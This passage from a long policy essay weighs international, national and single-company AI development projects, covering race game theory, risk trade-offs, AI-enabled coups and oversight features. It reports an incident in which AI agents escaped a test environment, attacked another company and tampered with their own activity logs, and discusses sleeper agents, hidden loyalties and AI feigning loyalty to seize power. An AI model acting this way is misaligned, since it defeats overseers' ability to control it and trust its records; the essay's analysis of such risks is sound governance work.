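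Another difference is that inspectors can track and count nuclear materials, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article that makes this argument, which also appears in Digi24's Romanian news report *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. This is a strong objection to any plan for recovering models that have already spread, but a weaker one to a plan for controlling the making of new ones. Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips in large data centers, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. The plan would have to start early, though, because inspectors cannot take back copied files.

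By 1946 atomic energy had destroyed two cities but had no proven commercial value, so an international monopoly would have displaced almost no existing business. AI is already in wide commercial use. Gibbons contrasts the strict custody of nuclear weapons with a business model that depends on distributing AI quickly and widely. Unlike stored uranium, AI can also act on its own. Gibbons describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. An AI authority would have to separate dangerous work from ordinary business, even though the same model may do both.

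Zaidi and Dafoe listed most of these differences in 2021 but still thought the case worth studying, mainly for how people made decisions and much less for the institutions they designed. Few other episodes show great powers seriously discussing how to avoid an arms race, or influential people in the leading country considering giving up its lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* compares Moscow's view that the Baruch Plan was an attempt to lock in an American advantage with China's recent reaction to calls for an AI slowdown.

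Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right about the decisions, and Gibbons about the technology. But her objections don't help people who want one AI project for the whole world, because private ownership, copying and commercial demand would make an AI monopoly harder to set up than the atomic one that failed. At least in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests, which might make a monopoly easier to set up.

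## One American or Western project

Unlike the Baruch Plan, which could not work without Soviet agreement, a national AI project would need no foreign government's consent, because the United States could merge its own companies or shut down all but one. Since 2024 several people have predicted, recommended or criticized such a project, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs.

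### A Manhattan Project for AI

On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on the team responsible for keeping superintelligence under control, published a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government might work with AI companies as the Defense Department works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies, so it wouldn't have to employ the researchers itself. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, companies would sell civilian versions, as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers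 to make the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting the project, but he also argues that it would be the least bad option. He thinks a private company probably can't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights, and that this alone makes a government project necessary. He also thinks competing labs would find it hard to slow down together, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. Regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and somebody has to make quick decisions with poor information. He admits he isn't confident the government would make those decisions well.

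The other well-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the top recommendation in the commission's 2024 report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation doesn't mention merging companies or banning rivals, so the program could become one more competitor. It also makes winning the race the program's purpose. Aschenbrenner wanted to win too, but partly so that the winner could be careful.

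Neither project exists. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up, but that the labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions and the democracies had not formed a coalition. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted the timing because he thought the forecast of AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

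In a December 2024 Forethought analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether such a project would be a good idea. They call the analysis a rough research note, and they answered readers' objections to it on the forum LessWrong. They define centralizing as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one project does *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training a model. Requiring a regulator to approve each company's training runs doesn't count as centralizing. They use "Western" to mean American, partly because London-based Google DeepMind has most of its data centers in the United States.

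### Racing inside the West

A single project would have no Western competitors, but how much safety this would add depends on how safe several competing companies would be. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could restrain several companies by regulating them. They also think competition can improve safety, since companies have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Centralization would therefore add much safety only if regulation were weak and these benefits of competition were small.

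There is some evidence that they are small. In 2025 a reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied to their users, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for consumer pressure, though he doubted that a government project would do much better by default. He added that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

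Davidson's preference for two projects is consistent with the race models. In those models, the final merger removes most of the danger, but merging the last two Western projects would still leave China as a competitor. So someone who also cares about how much power each project has can reasonably prefer two.

### Racing with China

A single project's effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States is far ahead, it can slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence without losing its lead. Davidson and Hadshar think safety work is most valuable in that period. Going faster early could therefore reduce racing later. A single project could use all the compute that American companies now divide among themselves, which might lengthen the lead.

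China might respond by centralizing too, perhaps more efficiently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 12 months ahead. Merging its projects saves it 6 months, but the Chinese response saves China 8. The lead shrinks to 10 months, and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even a longer lead helps safety only if the government is willing to use it up by slowing down. A president who had justified the project as the way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause.

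One reader objected that the analysis had missed the most important point, that a single project would probably be much slower. The reader's example was nuclear fusion, where many small projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until advocates of one large reactor design won most of the government's money and progress slowed drastically. Another reader replied that fusion had really been waiting for better magnets and electronics. Both could be partly right, but neither explanation is much evidence about AI, where companies already know how to make steady progress by adding compute. The Manhattan Project isn't a good counterexample, because hardly anybody in the West was working on a bomb before it, so it started an effort rather than merging several.

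Davidson and Hadshar listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation as reasons why merging might not lengthen the lead. They accepted that slowness could also be an argument for merging, because it gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI. But one of them disliked the idea of bureaucracy that slows everything and makes people less competent, because reducing AI risk takes competent people too. Other readers suggested better ways that merging could help slow development. A single project could pause to investigate a warning sign without losing customers to a rival, and a government that wanted to halt development would have to stop only one organization.

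Extra time is useful only if China doesn't use it to catch up. If it does, a slow American project would let China, which might be no more careful, lead at the decisive stage. Centralizing therefore reduces the danger from the international race if the merged project speeds up more than China does and then uses its lead to work on safety, or if China slows down as well.

### The case that a national project provokes its rivals

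Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for a national project are also reasons to avoid one. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to disarm another country's nuclear forces. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If so, the Chinese government would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

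Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. They think this is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and thousands of people.
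- China might think that it could still win. That requires a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

The last possibility undermines the best argument for centralizing, because a larger lead gives the project more room to slow down but also gives a rival more reason to attack. If China can steal the project's work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, force becomes more tempting. Tight security could even make an attack easier by putting the most important people and machines in fewer places.

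Katzke and Futerman also reject the common claim that each country has to race no matter what the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0, but hold back if it expects restraint, since 10 is better than 2. This is called a *trust dilemma*.

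With these payoffs, a country needs very little trust in the other for holding back to be the better choice. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back then has an expected value of 10q, and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect.

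The most doubtful number is the 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman justify the low number by saying that even the winner faces war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. A government that dismisses those dangers would put the number much higher, so the argument is more persuasive as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do.

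They admit that a government could reasonably race if it trusted its rival too little. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse that decision. So would an additional 15 percent chance that the American project would start a ruinous war.

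Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

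Their more important claim is that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. It isn't imposing the secrecy and technology controls that both sides used in the nuclear arms race, and its public statements don't suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American sources, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls.

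If they are right, announcing a project to beat China would create the competitor it was meant to beat. Public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs, though, and the Soviet bomb project was well hidden in 1946. But mistakenly waiting would be easier to correct than mistakenly starting. The United States could start a project later if it found evidence of a Chinese one, but a Chinese program begun in response to an American one would probably not stop because the Americans changed their minds.

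Rendall and colleagues also question what Aschenbrenner expects to happen after the United States wins. His plan requires China not to start a preventive war while it falls behind, and then to accept American safety rules. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They suggest sharing safety research instead, as the United States did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

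An analysis by RAND, an American research institute, reaches a narrower conclusion. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, it may make sense for the United States to dominate AI and suppress other countries' programs if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the attempt is most likely to provoke an attack under those conditions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to an "acceleration" strategy, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety along the way.

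### Power inside the United States

Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no rival companies, fewer outsiders would have the skill or incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay closer attention to one AI project than to five.

People outside the project would probably get worse AI as well. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best systems, but a monopoly could sell weaker ones at a high price and use the best to strengthen its own position. One reader thought this hardly mattered, because people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Davidson and Hadshar replied that they were worried instead about people inside the project having abilities nobody else had during those years, because even a short period of such inequality could make totalitarian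 rule more likely.

Centralizing would add little to this danger if several companies would otherwise become just as powerful, or if a single project had checks that its leaders couldn't remove. For example, the government might bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would authorize to approve or block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, so that the people managing the risks wouldn't be the only ones measuring them.

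Such a board would provide much of the accountability that the legitimacy standard requires, as long as the project obeyed the board. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful, and say they have seen no convincing answer.

Aschenbrenner thinks having no government project is the greater danger, because the head of a private company might then be able to overthrow the government. He notes that nobody tries to limit the government's nuclear power by giving companies their own arsenals. The American military could already seize power, but laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders have prevented it for centuries. By contrast, he says, AI labs' special arrangements for governing themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

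He is right that several unaccountable companies would not be a legitimate alternative. But he relies on soldiers and officials being willing to refuse orders, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that automation could let rulers do without them. Katzke and Futerman say that the AI itself would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions, and that a project built quickly and in secret would leave little time to work out those principles.

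### Protecting the model weights

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and the government's best security experts. But it might also employ more people. Davidson and Hadshar compare three labs of 100 people each with a merged project that the government expands to 1,000, any of whom could be a spy or make a mistake. They also think a national project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defenses were ready.

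The main objection from readers was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. One reader supposed that a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. Three projects with the same defenses would give it three chances. Even if dividing its effort cut the chance to 33 percent for each, it would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. The reader assumed that all three had equally good models, which may overstate the risk, since the least secure company may have the least worth stealing. But several projects limit each other's power only if they are roughly equal, so anyone who wants that benefit has to accept this risk.

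Hadshar and Davidson agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but replied that what matters is whether several could be secure enough. They expected the government could protect two to five projects at security level 4 and perhaps 5, the top two levels on RAND's scale. The crux is whether it could do so in time, and whether companies would accept the intrusive rules required. If it could protect one project but not three, security would be a strong argument for merging.

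Another reader said it was misleading to compare a fast single project with slower separate ones, because at the same level of capability the weights are equally valuable to a thief and the single project guards them better. Davidson and Hadshar answered that China would still be more motivated, because the American government's decision to pool everything would persuade Beijing that AGI was decisive and that the United States wanted to dominate. They accepted that China might interpret a project created for safety differently, but thought one created to beat China was much more likely.

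Merging the companies would not make their hardware secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using today's supply chains could install components that China had already tampered with. Most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, and moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. Competing companies buy from many of the same suppliers, so this risk isn't a reason to keep them separate, but it does weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that the government could lock the technology down once it took over.

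Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that merging would keep weights from criminals and weaker countries than that it would keep them from China. Better defenses exclude less skilled thieves, but China is very skilled and might try harder to steal the weights if the projects merged.

### The verdict and its weakest assumption

Davidson and Hadshar think centralizing would probably be harmful overall, because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but more sure that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They say they could be wrong if, for example, regulation failed, China didn't speed up much, or somebody designed a single project with reliable limits. They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable, so reformers should focus on making it a good one. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns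 more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for at least two.

One reader thought the whole conclusion depended on the view that AI is unlikely to escape human control, with the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. A human dictator can use AI to rule only if people control the AI, so if loss of control is likely, the priority is to make the first superintelligence safe, whoever owns it.

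They replied that centralizing might be bad even then, because a fiercer race with China would make loss of control more likely. They also said it wasn't obvious that rule by a human dictator would be better than rule by AI, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The first reply depends on China responding strongly. The second is about values, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

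### A break-even example

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that with several competing companies, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 10 percent and the chance that a small group illegitimately seizes power is 5 percent. With a single project, the risk of losing control falls to 7 percent and the risk of a power seizure rises to 15 percent. Assume that at most one of the two disasters happens.

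Let w be how bad a seizure of power is compared with loss of control, so that w = 1 means equally bad. The expected harm is 10 + 5w with several companies and 7 + 15w with a single project. The single project is better if

7 + 15w < 10 + 5w,

which means w < 0.3. So someone should support it only if they think a seizure of power is less than 0.3 times as bad as loss of control. To put it another way, they would have to prefer a certain seizure of power to a 30 percent chance of losing control of AI forever. A person who expects the dictatorship to collapse after 20 years might well accept that. A person who expects AI to make it permanent probably wouldn't.

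In general, the break-even value of w is the fall in the chance of losing control divided by the rise in the chance of a seizure. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Loss of control, several companies → one project | Seizure of power, several companies → one project | One project is better if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% → 7% | 5% → 15% | 0.3 |
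| Strong checks on the project | 10% → 7% | 5% → 8% | 1 |
| China speeds up in response | 10% → 9% | 5% → 15% | 0.1 |
| AI is much harder to control | 40% → 28% | 5% → 15% | 1.2 |

In the last case, the single project removes the same proportion of the danger as in the original example, but the danger starts out so much larger that even someone who thinks the two disasters equally bad should support merging. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that the risk is below 10 percent therefore matters a great deal. The strong-checks case shows that good design can also change the answer, which fits their view that a project's design matters more than the number of projects. If China's response raised the chance of losing control above 10 percent, the single project would be worse on both counts, and therefore worse overall for any value of w.

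### Why some people reject the calculation

Someone who treats legitimacy as a constraint will not choose a value for w. A judge may refuse to convict an innocent man even though the conviction would prevent a riot. She thinks that preventing riots doesn't give her the right to convict him, not that the conviction is slightly worse than the riot. Similarly, making loss of control a little less likely would not give a few officials the right to put everyone else under their power.

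The calculation also leaves out domination. In the original example, the single project has an 85 percent chance of avoiding a seizure of power, and those outcomes count as harmless unless AI escapes control. But people would still live under a project that could overpower them. Giving outsiders a reliable way to stop the project would answer this objection, but lowering the chance of a seizure would not.

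An American project also raises the question of whose value of w should count. It would impose its risks on everyone, and about 96 percent of people live outside the United States. Congress could authorize the project on behalf of Americans, but it has no standing to accept a greater risk of dictatorship for people in Nigeria or Brazil. Americans might also disagree about w, so a president who picked a value and went ahead would be settling a question the public had never discussed.

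The strict version of this position is hard to defend when the stakes are very high. If a single project would cut the chance of losing control from 90 percent to 10 percent, few people would reject it only because its authorization was flawed. A more plausible version treats legitimacy as a constraint until the danger is extreme, much as Buchanan and Keohane allow for emergencies. This version still requires some weighing of risks, because somebody has to decide whether the danger is extreme enough, and the people who want to run the project are the least suitable judges.

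The constraint also applies to the companies, since nobody outside them agreed to the 10 percent chance of losing control. Anyone who rejects a national project because it lacks consent therefore can't defend the present race on the same grounds. They would have to ask for several developers under real public control, or for a single project that Congress and other governments could shut down.

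## How one project could be captured by a few people

Congress's power to shut down a project would keep it accountable only while that power worked, and a few people at the top might find a way around it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. This prediction assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Whether control by a few people is wrong even if nobody abuses it is a separate question.

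They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the leader at first wants something much more modest. Some leaders might sincerely believe that holding back would lead to catastrophe.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry led to a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. Davidson and colleagues cite this as an example of officials refusing instructions they consider unethical. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they made it public and very damaging to Nixon.

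Bostrom and colleagues say that sitting rulers need willing soldiers and officials. Someone planning a coup needs them too, and has to find out which of them would help, but asking is dangerous. If AI systems did most of the soldiers' and officials' work, the plotter might need only the systems' obedience, which he might be able to test in private. Strikes would achieve little against a government that could replace the strikers, and the new ruler could also replace his own allies.

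Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI systems, each doing the work of a person. They assume the company has enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second and that AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

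Whether a military's commanders are copies of one AI model may matter as much as how many there are. In an invented example, suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten are copies of one AI model, they will probably make the same decision, so the chance is about 30 percent. Real officers influence each other, so the true difference would be smaller. Copying could also make a coup harder, since a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every post.

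### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for military and government systems to obey the law. But a president has authority over the armed forces, so a system that followed his orders would not look sinister. They imagine a military that, in a hurry to match a rival, trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. People might not notice the omission until the two conflicted.

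AI could also have a *hidden loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a chosen moment. Davidson and colleagues think it would be very hard today to give a major AI system a sophisticated hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. This would get easier if AI did most AI research, because few people would be watching and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next. Better detection methods might keep up, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the project they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

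The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else. Projects may keep their most powerful systems secret for safety reasons, and once AI can do the research, fewer employees will need to use them. The chief executive or a senior official could still demand full access. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to reserve the most capable systems for internal use.

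These dangers reinforce each other. A leader with exclusive access could get expert advice on how to make other systems loyal to him, and openly loyal systems inside a project could help build hidden loyalties into later ones.

### Which dangers are worse with one project

Exclusive access is the danger that a single project most clearly increases. Davidson and colleagues think government centralization could give the project a lead of many years. Even a short lead might be decisive once AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, a project four months ahead would have systems its nearest rival could hardly understand, let alone audit.

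Loyalty to one leader depends less on the number of projects. A president could ask five companies for obedient military systems just as he could ask one, and if one refused, another might accept. More companies also means more chief executives, each of whom might find it easy to insist on loyal AI inside the company. But a company can refuse the government's terms, and a government-owned project has no outside supplier to object.

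The number of suppliers matters more once the systems are in use. If the ten commanders in the earlier example were AI systems from three independent developers, the chance that all three models went along with the coup would be 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, instead of the 30 percent for a single model. Using several suppliers helps only if the coup needs all three models. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. They therefore recommend both that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

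Having several projects could raise or lower the risk of hidden loyalties. More projects mean more people who might try to insert one, but also more outsiders with the skill to find it. Suppose each project has a 4 percent chance that someone tries. If a single project has few competent outside auditors, and they catch 30 percent of attempts, the chance of an undetected hidden loyalty is 2.8 percent. With four projects and auditors who catch 90 percent, it is about 1.6 percent. If those auditors catch only 70 percent, it is 4.7 percent, worse than with one project. They would have to catch more than about 82 percent for four projects to be safer than one on this count. A hidden loyalty in one of four projects would also reach fewer institutions than a hidden loyalty in the only project, which Davidson and colleagues call a "single point of failure".

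They conclude that the risk is significantly higher with a single project but still serious with several. They advise governments to avoid centralizing unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any central project resistant to coups.

People who worry mainly about loss of control also have a reason to care about capture. If the AI systems only pretended to be loyal, a coup might succeed briefly before they took power for themselves. A person planning a coup would also have to hide the plan from most of the people who could have checked whether the AI was trustworthy. So, unlike in the break-even example for an American project, capture and loss of control aren't strict alternatives, and the risk of a coup in a single project may also raise its risk of losing control.

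### Seven safety features for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the US government is likely to centralize AGI development or whether it should. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she doesn't say how many experts she interviewed, what she asked them or how much they agreed. The proposals are thoughtful, but they aren't evidence of an expert consensus.

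The legal route Hastings-Woodhouse describes is the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to give one project so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban rivals without the government formally taking over any company. She says a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

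The project would have seven safety features:

- *Information escalation* would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff could also object anonymously through a representative, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
- *Pause protocols* would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once. Extending the halt would take increasingly senior approval. Before each new stage, the teams would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.
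- *Board oversight* would come from the board of technical experts mentioned earlier. Its members would be civilians, and it could block some uses of AI within the project as well as training runs. One model is the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.
- *Audit and risk monitoring* would add auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, to the separate risk-estimating team already described. The auditors would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked.
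- A *geopolitics division* would track foreign AI programs and prepare detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, theft of the model weights and a coup inside the project.
- A *verification project*, probably at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, possibly using controls built into chips.
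- An *automated research plan* would limit how much authority AI researchers could have and how much they could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a 30-fold increase in speed might require 30 times as many hours of human review.

For the emergency reports, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also expects the safety rules to delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model much more capable than today's is safe. She thinks the project should accept the delay and prepare for it.

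### Protection from accidents and protection from the project

Most of these features protect against accidents. They assume that the project's leaders want to avoid a disaster but might miss a warning, or ignore one in a hurry. The pause rules look particularly good for that purpose, because junior staff often see a problem first. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line.

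A leader who wants to seize power poses a different problem from loss of control, because the AI doesn't have to malfunction. A system that did exactly what the project's director wanted could pass many tests for loss of control, and it would be the system he needed to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risks of concentrated power are beyond her scope but deserve serious consideration, and that they already exist in the AI companies.

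The gap is clearest in her board. She wants it to judge technical safety and leave decisions about how to use AI to other parts of the government, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. This is reasonable, but it means the board could block the training of an unsafe model without being able to stop the project from using a safe one to spy on the president's opponents. The board might still help indirectly, since it would have to approve giving a model access to additional systems.

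Other features also give the public a little protection. Employees could use the dissent channel and whistleblower laws to expose an attempted power grab. An inspector general's reports would go to Congress, and the unclassified parts would become public. The limit on automated research would keep more people involved, any of whom might object, and would slow the growth of the project's lead. The verification project could help assure foreign governments that the United States was keeping an agreement, but it would not restrain the American government at home.

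Only the plan for responding to an internal coup directly addresses capture. It might involve emergency shutdowns or military intervention, so it would work only if the military didn't already depend on the project's AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the office that would write the plan in the Defense Department. That might be a good choice if the threat came from the project's director, but not if it came from the president or the military.

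Her design lacks some of the measures Davidson and colleagues recommend. They want auditors to look specifically for hidden loyalties, and they want security that even senior executives cannot bypass. They also want projects to share their best systems with several independent groups, so that critics don't have to rely on weaker AI. A single project could adopt all of these measures, although sharing makes the weights harder to protect. However, it could not give the military several independent suppliers.

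### Concentration of power among the risks

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a warning about an *intelligence explosion*, in which automated research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

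Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the dangers of AI. Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. Concentration of power comes third, but the list isn't ranked by severity. Chan and colleagues give no probabilities and call for urgent attention to all three dangers, so their warning doesn't support treating either coups or loss of control as minor compared with the other.

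They argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. An intelligence explosion could quickly give one actor that ability. If AI fully automated AI research, returns to research effort stayed at recent levels, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

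Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of compute or data, or tasks that are hard to automate, could prevent this, and that the spread of AI to other actors could help preserve checks on power. Their agreement with *AI-Enabled Coups* is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson co-wrote both and the newer paper cites the older one. Still, several leading AI scientists, including two senior figures at frontier companies, put their names to the concern.

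Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to slow automated AI research, but they warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow every company except one it favors. A government could use such powers to create a single project without announcing it.

### Checks that depend on the people they check

The strongest objection to internal safeguards is that the people they restrain may control them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. A special inspector general for AI would hold a similar office. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be harder to remove if Congress protected its members, but it would still rely on the project for information, and the project's records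 might be unreliable. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they argue that a safeguard is harder to remove if it works efficiently and many people understand its purpose. The attempt might also alert everybody else, as Nixon's did. Safeguards can deter even leaders who could eventually defeat them, because some people may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know who will have the most powerful AI also have a selfish reason to support limits on whoever gets it.

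Their best reply is that one person can't remove every safeguard alone. They give the example of technically enforced terms of service, under which an AI company builds limits into the systems it sells to the government. I think this is right, but it is a better defense of several companies than of a single government project, because a project that both built and used the AI could rewrite its own terms. The same protection would require somebody outside the project to control something it needed. For example, Congress could fund it in short installments, or a separate agency could run its data centers. If several countries owned the project, their governments could vote on how it was run.

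Any of these arrangements would have to come early. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues for setting up institutions now to guard against extreme concentrations of power. This is harder for an American project because a president might be able to start it under the Defense Production Act, while the board would need a new act of Congress. A project on the scale Aschenbrenner predicts would need trillions of dollars, so Congress could refuse to fund it until the board existed. If Congress funded the project first, a president who didn't want a board could veto the bill to create one.

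## One trusted company, and whether good intentions are enough

A single project could also belong to a company. One company could become the only developer of frontier AI because its rivals stood aside, or because it got so far ahead that they gave up. People who would accept this usually trust that company to be careful. OpenAI once promised to stand aside for such a company, and critics accuse Anthropic of trying to become one.

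### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

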